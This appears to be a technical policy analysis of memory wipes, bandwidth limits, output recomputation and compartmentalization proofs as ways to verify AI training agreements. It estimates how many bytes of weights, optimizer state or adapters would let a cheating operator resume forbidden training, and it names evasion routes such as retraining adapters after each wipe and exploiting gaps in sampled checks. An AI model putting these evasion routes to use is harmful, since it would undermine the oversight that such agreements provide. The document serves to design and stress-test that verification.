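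A prover facing a wipe has an easier problem, because it needs to round the averages only once per wipe, and the error then fades instead of building up. After 1,000 steps, 37% of a rounding error in v remains. A prover that rounds once a day therefore probably needs fewer bits than training that rounds at every step.

*Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rounds Adam's two running averages to 8 bits and checks whether the next update could differ from the exact one by more than 1% of the learning rate. Any pair of averages that fails the check stays in 32 bits. The researchers tested the method on a 125-million-parameter language model and a small image classifier, with four training runs of each. The averages shrank by about 70%, but the whole checkpoint shrank by only about half because the weights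 were stored exactly.

After Zhang and colleagues resumed training for 100 steps, the language model's loss differed from that of an exact restart by about 0.0001 or less on average. A hundred steps is only a tenth of the period that v covers, so slower damage might not have appeared. Still, their standard is much stricter than a prover's would be, because if a run can recover from losing both averages, it doesn't need them to be accurate to within 1%.

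*BitSnap* (2025) reports a 16-fold reduction in the size of stored weights but only a twofold reduction for optimizer states. The 16-fold reduction comes from storing each checkpoint as changes to an earlier one. A wipe would erase the earlier checkpoint too, so a prover couldn't rely on this method unless that checkpoint was an approved model.

### Optimizers that keep fewer numbers

*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that low-bit storage keeps the same statistics in a smaller form. Choosing an optimizer that tracks fewer statistics also saves space. Muon keeps only an average gradient for each matrix of weights, and adjusts the matrix as a whole so that a few strong patterns don't dominate the update. *Motif 3* (2026) notes that the developers still used AdamW, a close variant of Adam, for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), the output layer and a few smaller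 parameters. A Muon run's state is therefore slightly larger than one average per parameter.

Muon is the only one of these methods with evidence that it works at the model size in question. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI pretrained a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with a Muon variant, without any sudden jumps in the loss. With Muon, the training state for a model of that size is about 6 TB.

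Other optimizers keep even less. Wang describes how Adafactor replaces v with one number for each row and column of a matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that means 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. APOLLO keeps much smaller, compressed versions of both averages and uses them only to scale each new gradient. Wang tested these optimizers on models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

| What survives the wipe | Bytes per parameter | Size for a trillion parameters | Largest pretraining test |
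|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, both Adam averages at 32 bits | 10 | 10 TB | Ordinary practice |
| 16-bit weights, one 32-bit average (Muon) | 6 | 6 TB | 1 trillion parameters (*Kimi K2*) |
| 16-bit weights, both averages at 8 bits | 4 | 4 TB | 1.1 billion (Wang) |
| 16-bit weights, both averages at 4 bits | 3 | 3 TB | 3.4 billion (Zhan and colleagues) |
| 16-bit weights, one average at 4 bits | 2.5 | 2.5 TB | 3.4 billion (Zhan and colleagues) |
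| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 2 TB | At least 350 million (Topollai and Choromanska) |

The weights now account for most of the state, and they may be harder to shrink than those of a finished model, because even low-bit training keeps a more precise copy of them. A prover could save 1.5 TB by rounding the weights to 4 bits at every wipe, but this might erase part of each day's progress. The compression experiments above don't show how much progress would be lost, since Zhang and colleagues kept the weights exact and Zhan and colleagues compressed only the optimizer state. A cautious verifier could assume that 4 bits is enough and count 500 GB per trillion parameters.

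Even 500 GB is 466 times the size of a gibibyte. But a training run spreads its state over all its machines, so the verifier has to compare the size of that state with the machines' combined residual memory. If each of a rack's 18 trays kept a gibibyte, about 104 racks could together hold the 2 TB of weights, and 26 racks could hold 500 GB. A large data centre has more than 104 racks.

### How compactly machines can exchange progress

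In ordinary large-scale training, many copies of the model train on different data and combine their gradients after every step. To train over slow connections, researchers have found ways to send far less between copies, and their results show how few bytes are needed to describe a stretch of training.

DiLoCo (2023) lets each copy of the model train alone for many steps, then averages the changes in the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model with two machines that exchanged changes every 500 steps. Traffic between the machines fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. A full set of changes takes up 32 GB, so 100 GB allows only a handful of exchanges. The test is therefore better evidence about traffic than about the quality of a long run.

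SparseLoCo, which *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced, sends only the largest changes. It divides each weight matrix into blocks of 4,096 weights and picks the 64 that changed most in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for the size of the change and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

A full set of 32-bit changes for the block would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Each machine adds its unsent changes to a local record, called the error-feedback buffer, so it can send them in later rounds.

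Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used this method to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the ordinary internet. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, 16.9 on average, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. In each round, they trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a conventional data centre on about twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the data and training recipes differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression. A frontier run would probably need far more than twenty copies, and combining updates may become harder with more copies.

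For a trillion-parameter model, one compressed update would take

4 TB ÷ 146 ≈ 27 GB

This is 0.22 bits per parameter for 30 steps of one copy's training. Lidin and colleagues calculate that each position needs at least 7.36 bits in theory. Reaching that minimum would reduce the update to about 18 GB, but they found that the encoding needed to approach it was too slow.

### Why an update can't replace the weights

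A 27 GB update can't replace 2 TB of weights, because it records only what changed in the last 30 steps and is useless to a machine that has lost the weights it applies to. Every participant in the Covenant-72B run already had those weights, but machines in a wiped data centre would have them only if the agreement allowed the machines to reload them.

The prover could in principle regenerate the original random weights from a short seed and apply every update since then, but storing those updates would take far more space than storing the weights. Going by its token counts, the Covenant-72B run had about 5,500 rounds, with an average of 16.9 participants each producing an update of about 2 GB. The updates total roughly 180 TB, while the finished weights take 144 GB at 16 bits.

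Added together, the updates take up about as much space as the weights themselves. Each update changes about 1.6% of the weights, but different ones each time, so after thousands of rounds the total change is dense, meaning that it has a number for almost every parameter.

Low-communication training also makes each machine's own state larger. A participant in the Covenant-72B run had to hold the full weights, both AdamW averages and the error-feedback buffer, which adds another number per parameter. Losing the buffer would do the least harm, because it fades by 5% each round and so mostly holds changes left over from the last 20 rounds, or about seven hours of that run.

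What these methods do reduce is the traffic that a forbidden run needs between machines, which matters for agreements that also limit bandwidth.

### Reinforcement learning on an approved model

Everything so far assumes that the prover is pretraining a model the agreement doesn't allow. If the prover is instead training an approved model further, the wipe disrupts training much less, because only the delta and its optimizer state have to survive.

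With an adapter, the trained weights and the optimizer state are both small. The rank-16 adapter in the earlier example has 16.8 million parameters and takes 33.6 MB. Adam keeps averages only for the parameters it trains, and these averages add 134 MB, for a total of 168 MB. A gibibyte could hold six such training states. For Llama-3.1-8B with one trained vector per layer, the whole training state takes about 1.3 MB.

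Reinforcement learning that adjusts every weight leaves a much larger state. DeepSeek's R1-Zero would need about 240 GB for the weights that changed, and Adam's averages for all 671 billion parameters would take another 5.4 TB. The averages cover even the 86% of weights whose 16-bit values stayed the same, because every weight still receives gradients. A prover that kept only the 240 GB would lose the averages and any changes still too small to show up in a 16-bit weight. The next day's training would have to build those changes up again.

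Clearing the optimizer's averages could do more harm in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model has to generate long attempts before each step, so fewer steps may fit into a day. R1-Zero's training took a little over 8,000 steps. If a run of that length lasted a month, it would take about 270 steps a day, fewer than the thousand that v averages over. However, Topollai and Choromanska cite earlier research in which clearing the optimizer state helped reinforcement learning, so the harm isn't certain. A prover using an adapter could largely avoid the problem, since its averages are small enough to keep.

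Continued pretraining is different even when the base is approved. By the earlier estimate, a one-gibibyte adapter can absorb the information in about a billion tokens. A run that reads ten trillion tokens in 60 days reads about 167 billion a day, so it would fill that adapter in about nine minutes. The adapter would last longer in practice because the estimate overstates what the model has to keep, but to last until the next daily wipe, it would have to absorb about 167 times as many tokens as estimated.

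## How much unwipeable memory should an agreement allow?

The clearest published answer comes from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post that compares quick ways to enforce an agreement. It considers a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 GB of memory each, and assumes that the smallest model a prover would want to keep takes 1 GB:

1 GB ÷ (100 × 192 GB) = 1/19,200 ≈ 0.005%

A wipe would therefore have to cover more than 99.99% of the rack's memory. According to the post, wipes may be impractical because developers' hardware and firmware may be too poorly understood for a verifier to reach that share. The right limit may be looser or far stricter, depending on what the agreement forbids.

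### Testing the one-gigabyte assumption

An agreement should state its limit in bytes, because a forbidden model takes up the same number of bytes in any rack, while a percentage allows more as racks grow. A limit of one ten-thousandth of memory would allow 1.9 GB in the post's rack. It would allow 3 GB in an NVIDIA GB200 rack, which has 30.5 TB of fast memory according to Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief for limiting the traffic of inference machines. It would allow 50 GB in the 500 TB that Amodo Design uses for a rack with its disks.

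An estimate of 1 GB for the smallest capable model is reasonable today but leaves no margin. At 2.5 bits per parameter, 1 GB holds 3.2 billion parameters. Hunyuan 4B, which matched a reasoning model twice its size on GPQA Diamond, would take 1.3 GB at that precision. If capability per parameter keeps doubling every 3.3 months, a model as good as Hunyuan 4B will fit in 1 GB within about six weeks.

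For other things a prover might keep, a 1 GB limit is far too low or far too high. A trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, and the state of an unfinished training run takes at least as much, so an agreement that only forbids large training runs could allow far more than 1 GB. But if the machines reload a capable base model after every wipe, 1 GB is far too much, because dozens of adapters fit in it.

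### Adding up what remains

A limit that looks strict for each machine can still allow a large total. At 1 GiB per compute tray, an 18-tray rack can keep about 19 GB, and a thousand such racks can keep about 19 TB. That is nearly twice the 10 TB needed to store the full state of a trillion-parameter training run. The limit therefore has to apply to a communicating group, meaning all the machines that can combine their retained data before the next wipe.

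The verifier also has to count any memory that its random questions could have missed. A thousand racks with 30.5 TB each hold 30.5 PB, and 50 GB is one part in 610,000 of that. By the 3/f rule, the verifier needs about 1.8 million questions for a 95% chance of detecting that much unfilled memory. This takes half an hour at one question per millisecond, and less if several devices ask at once.

### What arrives after the wipe

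A machine that starts empty can receive data from outside its group, up to a limit that depends on its connection:

bytes received ≤ bandwidth × time since the wipe

At 100 KB per second, a machine receives at most 6 MB in a minute. At 10 MB per second, it can receive 864 GB in a day.

Inference needs some bandwidth, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of 1,250. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests 100 KB per second for a rack. It divides Google's reported 480 trillion tokens a month among roughly 3 million GPU equivalents and gets about 20 KB per second for a rack of 100 GPU equivalents. This is an average, and a busy rack needs more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 at full speed need about 1.4 MB per second. In their hardware tests, text, image and video generation all stayed below 1 MB per second, with images reaching 700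 KB per second.

Lucid Computing allows for heavier use. It sizes its rack for a model with an estimated 6 trillion parameters, which could read up to 450,000 tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB per second, or 5 to 6 MB with network packaging. Requests full of images could need 30 to 60 MB per second. The brief recommends a limit of 125 MB per second so that honest operators never notice it. The table gives the most that a rack could receive under each limit.

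| Limit per rack | In a minute | In an hour | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | 6 MB | 360 MB | 8.6 GB |
| 1 MB/s | 60 MB | 3.6 GB | 86 GB |
| 10 MB/s | 600 MB | 36 GB | 864 GB |
| 125 MB/s | 7.5 GB | 450 GB | 10.8 TB |

With daily wipes and Lucid Computing's limit, a rack could receive the whole training state of a trillion-parameter model between one wipe and the next. Even a wipe that erased every byte would then do little to stop the run. A single budget should therefore cover both quantities:

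residual memory + bandwidth × wipe interval ≤ budget

Reloading the approved models needs an exception to the traffic limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading a model pushed traffic well above their limit of 1 MB per second, and a 500 GB model would take almost six days to load at that speed. The post's solution is a fast channel for approved weights that doesn't count toward the limit. This is safe only if the channel rejects every file whose hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents) isn't on the agreed list. Cankaya considers checking a deployed system against such a list unambiguous, unlike deciding which models belong on it.

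### What a rack can compute for itself

A rack with an approved model and some ordinary text can train on its own and fill its memory with new weights without receiving anything more. Some researchers' argument that frequent wipes and bandwidth limits together cap a rack's undeclared state is therefore wrong as stated, because it assumes the rack can accumulate only what its links deliver between wipes.

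A corrected version uses the earlier definition of S(C), the fewest surviving bytes from which a prover can obtain a capability with computation C. Let R be the residual memory, B the bandwidth, T the time between wipes and F the rack's computing speed. The wipe protects against a capability if

R + B × T < S(F × T)

Bandwidth limits what the rack can learn from elsewhere, and the time between wipes limits what it can work out alone.

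For frontier pretraining on a single rack, the computing term is tiny. Lucid Computing assumes that a 72-GPU rack sustains about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second during training, or 2.5 × 10²² per day. Its reference frontier run reads 40 trillion tokens and takes 10²⁷ operations, so one rack would do a forty-thousandth of the work in a day and need 110 years to finish. The original argument is therefore nearly right for large runs on isolated racks. But a thousand racks communicating at full speed could do 2.5% of the run in a day, so F has to cover the whole group.

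No practical wipe interval, however, would prevent a prover from fine-tuning an approved model if the machines could obtain the training examples again after each wipe. A model with 6 trillion parameters that uses 400 billion of them per token takes about 2.4 × 10¹² operations for each training token. At Lucid Computing's speed, a rack could train an adapter for it on about 120,000 tokens per second, so ten passes over a million-token set would take less than a minute and a half. A daily or hourly wipe would erase the adapter, but the prover could train it again each time.

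Racks might also try to train together over their slow links. Lucid Computing estimates that under its limit, a covert run for a 60-trillion-parameter model would need at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as an ordinary one. Part of this penalty comes from a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, and the penalty falls tenfold if the limit rises tenfold. An AI research tool produced the analysis, and nobody has yet built or attacked the design. The brief's claims are weaker for models no larger than today's. For those, the verifier should keep the budget for each group small instead of relying on the penalty.

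### A budget for each kind of agreement

The sizes in the earlier sections are the smallest that anyone has demonstrated, or cautious guesses a little below that, and none is a proven minimum. A budget therefore needs a safety margin. If capability per parameter doubles every 3.3 months, a tenfold margin lasts about 11 months. The table therefore divides each size by ten and assumes that the parties measure again every year.

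| The agreement forbids | Bytes that would have to survive | Budget per communicating group | Does a wipe that leaves 1 GiB per tray meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming a frontier training run | 500 GB per trillion parameters, with weights at 4 bits | 50 GB | Yes, for a group of up to two racks |
| Keeping a full-size model | 125 GB per trillion parameters, at 1 bit | 12.5 GB | Only for a group of up to 11 trays |
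| Keeping a small capable model | 1.3 to 4 GB | 130 to 400 MB | No, one tray exceeds it |
| Keeping a delta on an approved model | 34 MB for a common adapter, under 1 KB for the smallest | None that a wipe could enforce | No |

The last column assumes that the disks are outside the wiped group. If they are inside, the roughly 110 TB of spare flash in a rack exceeds every budget, with or without the margin.

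The top two budgets grow with the smallest model the agreement forbids. If the agreement forbids only runs for models of 6 trillion parameters or more, the budget for resuming a run is 300 GB, and groups of up to 15 racks would meet it. A prover could then resume runs for smaller models, so the parties have to decide which model sizes worry them before they can set a budget.

A better wiping program would help with whole models. If each tray kept only 100 MB, as the Raspberry Pi did in Amodo Design's trial, a rack would keep 1.8 GB. Groups of six racks would then stay within the 12.5 GB budget, and groups of 27 would stay within the 50 GB budget. A single tray would just meet the budget for small models, but it would have to be isolated from the other trays, which a GB200 rack is designed to connect.

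Traffic also uses up part of the budget. Suppose the agreement forbids resuming a trillion-parameter run and each rack is its own group. The rack's 19 GB of residual memory leaves about 31 GB for data arriving between wipes. Traffic would fill that in three and a half days at 100 KB per second, eight and a half hours at 1 MB per second, 51 minutes at 10 MB per second, and four minutes at Lucid Computing's 125 MB per second. Daily wipes would meet this budget only if traffic were limited to about 355 KB per second, which is enough for average text traffic but not for a rack running at full speed.

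The tenfold margin may be stricter than necessary for training runs, because the verifier has a new chance to catch the surviving state at every wipe. Cankaya borrows a standard from cryptography for opponents who want to cheat without being caught. Under this standard, cheating is no longer worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. Even if each check is weak, 60 checks over a run can be enough to meet that condition.

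### Moving the disks and wiping faster

Moving the disks out of the racks is the most valuable change because it removes the spare flash and shortens the wipe to about 43 minutes. Any data from the disks then counts as bandwidth, except approved files. Operators would also have to rearrange their data centres.

Keeping only a few disks in each rack would make a wipe fast enough but could still leave too much unwipeable memory. Lucid Computing's rack has only 4 TB of storage, which would take about 22 minutes to fill at the speed Amodo Design measured if all 18 trays wrote their shares in parallel. But spare capacity of even 3% would be 120 GB, more than any budget in the table.

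A 43-minute wipe once a day idles the machines 3% of the time, not counting the reload. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification that costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Applied to lost working time, a 10% limit allows a 43-minute wipe about every seven hours, and a 1% limit allows one about every three days. The post's one-minute interval is impossible when each wipe takes 43 minutes.

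With the disks gone, sending random numbers to the machines may be faster than having them compute their own. Over a 400-gigabit link, sending a rack's 30.5 TB would take about ten minutes. A ten-minute wipe could run every 100 minutes and take up 10% of the machines' time. Streaming also has the stronger security proof, but it allows one bit per block, which adds up to about 0.9 GB per rack with 4 KiB blocks. The verifier would have to count that in the budget or use larger blocks.

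Switching off the power might be faster still, because main memory and GPU memory lose their contents without it. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reports that most of the memory modules it tested were unlikely to yield useful data ten seconds after shutdown at room temperature. For one module, the company recommends waiting two minutes. The tests covered only DDR4 and DDR5 modules without error correction, so server and GPU memory could take a different amount of time. The verifier would also have to control the power supply and confirm that every component had lost power, and switching off the power doesn't erase flash or firmware. This method would work best alongside a proof of erasure, as a check that doesn't depend on hash functions or time limits.

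### Recomputing a sample of the outputs

No wipe can meet a budget for deltas, so an agreement that covers them needs to check what the machines do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that records a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes and later picks some at random. The prover then has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where other machines rerun the work with the declared model.

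A model with a delta answers at least some requests differently from the approved model, so rerunning those requests would expose it, however small the delta. Checking a random sample also takes little compute. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks give a 96% chance of detecting a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records.

Even 0.1% of a data centre's requests can be a large number. If the data centre answers a billion requests a day, the same 3,200 checks could miss hundreds of thousands of false records. A prover that used a forbidden model for only a thousand requests would have about a 0.3% chance of being caught. Recomputation therefore suits agreements about mass use, such as automated AI research, better than agreements about weapons, where a few conversations might be enough to cause harm.

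Recomputation would also reduce the amount of outgoing traffic that the verifier has to treat as suspect. If the verifier can explain 99.9% of what leaves a rack, a 10 MB/s link carries at most 864 MB of unexplained data a day instead of 864 GB. Recomputation helps less with incoming traffic, because users can write anything in their requests and the device isn't designed to constrain them, so the verifier still needs a firm limit on what comes in.

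This requires the prover to make its inference repeatable. Cankaya argues that repeatability needs little beyond a record of the hardware, the software and the number of requests that the machines processed together at each step. The approach also requires storing the original data for as long as the verifier may ask about it, and a secure facility that might need three racks of computers. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of the recording device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

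### Proving that memory is in use

Between wipes, the verifier could check that a rack's memory is occupied by approved work. Part of this is straightforward because the approved weights are known in advance. The verifier can ask for random pieces of them and time the answers, as it does after a wipe, but without stopping the machines.

The rest of the memory is harder to account for. In Lucid Computing's example, the model's weights take 6 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB of GPU memory, leaving about 7 TB for intermediate results, which depend on users' requests and change constantly. The verifier would have to use recomputed work to estimate how much memory the declared requests needed, then compare that with what the rack has.

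Such estimates are much coarser than a wipe. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a target of accounting for more than 95% of the computation. If a memory check were equally precise, it could leave 675 GB of GPU memory unexplained in one rack, which is over a thousand times the budget for a small model. However, the check can limit computing between wipes, which a wipe cannot do. Honest operators may also have trouble passing the check, because generating text often leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle while it waits for memory. The verifier would have to allow this idle capacity or require filler work, which uses electricity.

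### Proofs of compartmentalization

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols that let a prover show that its work is compartmentalized without revealing its model or data. Every job has to start from a fixed set of files and stay within limits on its input, output and computation. The paper argues that no frontier training run could pass, even with algorithms designed to do so.

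The margin is very wide. A co-author compares an inference request with a million tokens of input to a training run on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards. Reproducing the run's final weights would take about a million times as much data and computation as the request.

This may protect against frontier training better than any budget in bytes. If the proofs work as argued and the verifier enforces them, a surviving training state is useless because the prover can't continue the run without breaking the limits. But nobody has published a test of the protocols on a working data centre, and their security rests on arguments about future training algorithms.

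The proofs help much less with small changes. Limits large enough for a million-token request (about 2 MB) can't exclude steering vectors and tiny adapters. The proofs also don't show that the fixed files contain an approved model. A wipe followed by a checked reload would supply that evidence, so the two methods complement each other.

### Choosing weaker or narrower approved models

If a few hundred bytes can bring out an ability that the approved model already has, the parties can only prevent this by approving models without that ability. They should test each candidate by fine-tuning it as a prover might, with deltas up to the size of the agreed budget. A model that becomes dangerous in the test doesn't belong on the approved list, however it normally behaves. The test could miss a better delta, so it gives weaker assurance than a physical limit, but it checks what a model can do with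 the allowed bytes, which a byte count doesn't.

Removing a subject from the training data gives a better margin where it works. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the biology text that did not restore the missing knowledge would fit in a gibibyte, so a wipe as good as Amodo Design expects would have been enough. If the result holds for larger models and better training methods, and the parties control which texts the machines can read, a prover would have to carry a separate capable model through the wipe instead of a delta. The budget of 130 to 400 MB for small models would then apply.

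Strict approval would require governments and companies to stop using their strongest models on any machine the agreement covers, and to agree on the tests. One alternative is to divide the hardware. General-purpose models could run only where the verifier recomputes outputs and screens them for forbidden uses, while filtered or weaker models could run with only wipes and bandwidth limits.

### Objections to wipes

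The value of a wipe depends on how much unexplained traffic the other checks let through. Some researchers question whether wipes are needed, arguing that a rack's memory contents don't matter if the verifier checks every bit that leaves the rack. That would be true if the checking were perfect, but sampling always leaves some unexplained traffic, and a prover with months to accumulate state could make better use of it than one whose machines are wiped every day. If recomputation became nearly exact and covered all traffic, the case for stopping the machines every day would be weak.

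A more serious objection is that nobody can list every place in a modern server that stores data. Cankaya treats all chips that a party didn't make itself as untrusted, even after inspection, and a proof of erasure covers only the memory that the verifier knows about. Physical inspection can find undeclared drives and boards, but it can't show that a complicated chip contains no extra storage. According to the budget table, the unknown storage would have to be large to matter for some agreements. Tens of undiscovered gigabytes per group are implausible in ordinary processors and firmware once the disks are gone. But a few undiscovered kilobytes are quite likely, which is another reason not to rely on wipes against deltas.

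Wipes could also cause disputes. A faulty memory chip or a slow network switch can look like cheating, and a government accused unfairly may leave the agreement. Cankaya recommends testing the system in advance to learn which faults are common, and agreeing that each unexplained failure will lead to more disclosure until the parties can attribute it to error or malice. This problem is worse for smaller budgets, because a verifier looking for a few hundred megabytes has to react to failures that a verifier looking for 50 GB could ignore.

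Finally, wipes do nothing about machines that the verifier doesn't know exist, which limits the benefit of a stricter memory budget. If one AI chip in a thousand lay outside the agreement, a prover could already train on those chips at full speed, so slowing the declared chips by much more than a factor of 1,000 would gain little. For large training runs, a budget that permits some leakage can therefore be good enough. This argument doesn't apply to finished models, because a few undeclared machines are enough to run one, and wiping the declared machines wouldn't remove it from them.
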